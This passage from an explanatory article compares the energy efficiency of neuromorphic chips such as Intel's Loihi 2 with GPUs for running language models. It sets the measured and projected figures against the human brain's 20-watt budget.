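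Stiefel and Coggan would object that producing text doesn't prove human-like intelligence, which they think also requires agency and the ability to adapt. Nobody can measure the energy needed for abilities that AI doesn't have yet. But their conclusion holds only if those abilities take hundreds of millions of times more power than the ones AI already has, and they give no evidence of this. The human brain runs its highest abilities and all its others on the same 20 watts.

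### What brain-inspired chips have achieved

Stiefel and Coggan, like Cannell, think that matching the brain's efficiency will probably take hardware that works more like a brain. Engineers call such hardware neuromorphic. It usually keeps memory next to the circuits that use it and does work only when an artificial neuron sends a signal, so inactive neurons use little energy.

The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) describes one of the larger of these machines, China's Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion artificial neurons and 100 billion synapses and draws about 2,000 watts. A human brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many synapses. At the same power per synapse, a machine matching the brain's count would draw 2 to 20 megawatts. The survey also reports that IBM's NorthPole chip, which places memory beside its processors, was up to five times as energy-efficient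 as the H100, though this was on image recognition.

For language models, the most detailed measurements come from Intel's Loihi 2. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a model with 370 million weights that replaces most multiplication with addition. They compared it with similar-sized conventional models on Nvidia's Jetson, a small GPU for portable devices, and with the same model on an H100. Each system handled one request at a time:

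| Hardware | Millijoules per token written | Millijoules per token read |
|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | 405 | 3.7 |
| Jetson, conventional models | 719–1,200 | 4.4–17.9 |
| H100, same model as Loihi 2 | 9,800–10,100 | 0.9–6.1 |

When writing text, Loihi 2 used about half as much energy as the Jetson, or less, and about a twenty-fifth as much as the H100. But an H100 handling a single request leaves nearly all its capacity unused. When the H100 had many tokens to process in parallel, as in reading a 16,000-token input, it used a quarter as much energy as Loihi 2. Abreu and colleagues call their Loihi 2 figures preliminary estimates and expect further improvements.

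Loihi 2 compares less favourably with a busy data centre. The full GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6 would use about 330 millijoules per token, slightly less than Loihi 2, while using 86 times as many weights for each token. Loihi 2's model is also weak for its size, averaging 39.6% on six standard tests, against 51.1% for a conventional model with 500 million weights.

Larger savings are mostly projections. In *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same type to set many of its internal signals to zero, which removed up to 76% of the arithmetic with little loss of quality. A neuromorphic chip can skip the zeros, while a GPU mostly can't. They project a 16-fold saving over a small GPU running a conventional model, but they calculated this from earlier measurements on Loihi 2 and did not run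 the new model on the chip. The energy figures in *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) are also calculated, from counts of operations and memory transfers.

*SymbolicLight V2* (Liu, 2026) measured a working system, a 194-million-weight model on a reconfigurable chip, and shows how far a real device can be from the theory. About 83% of the card's energy went to keeping it switched on with the model loaded, so skipping work saved energy mainly by finishing each token sooner. The model also performed worse than a conventional one trained on the same budget, so the test can't show a saving at equal quality.

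Ordinary AI has adopted some of the same ideas. *Modern Neuromorphic AI* (2026) notes that leading language models can now run with 4-bit internal signals, which are closer to the all-or-nothing spikes of neurons. This reduces the advantage that specialised chips can offer.

Olin-Ammentorp sees more promise in cheap, dense memory built into the processor and in machines that keep learning while they work. Both would help most in a robot or a portable device, which serves one user and can't save energy by batching.
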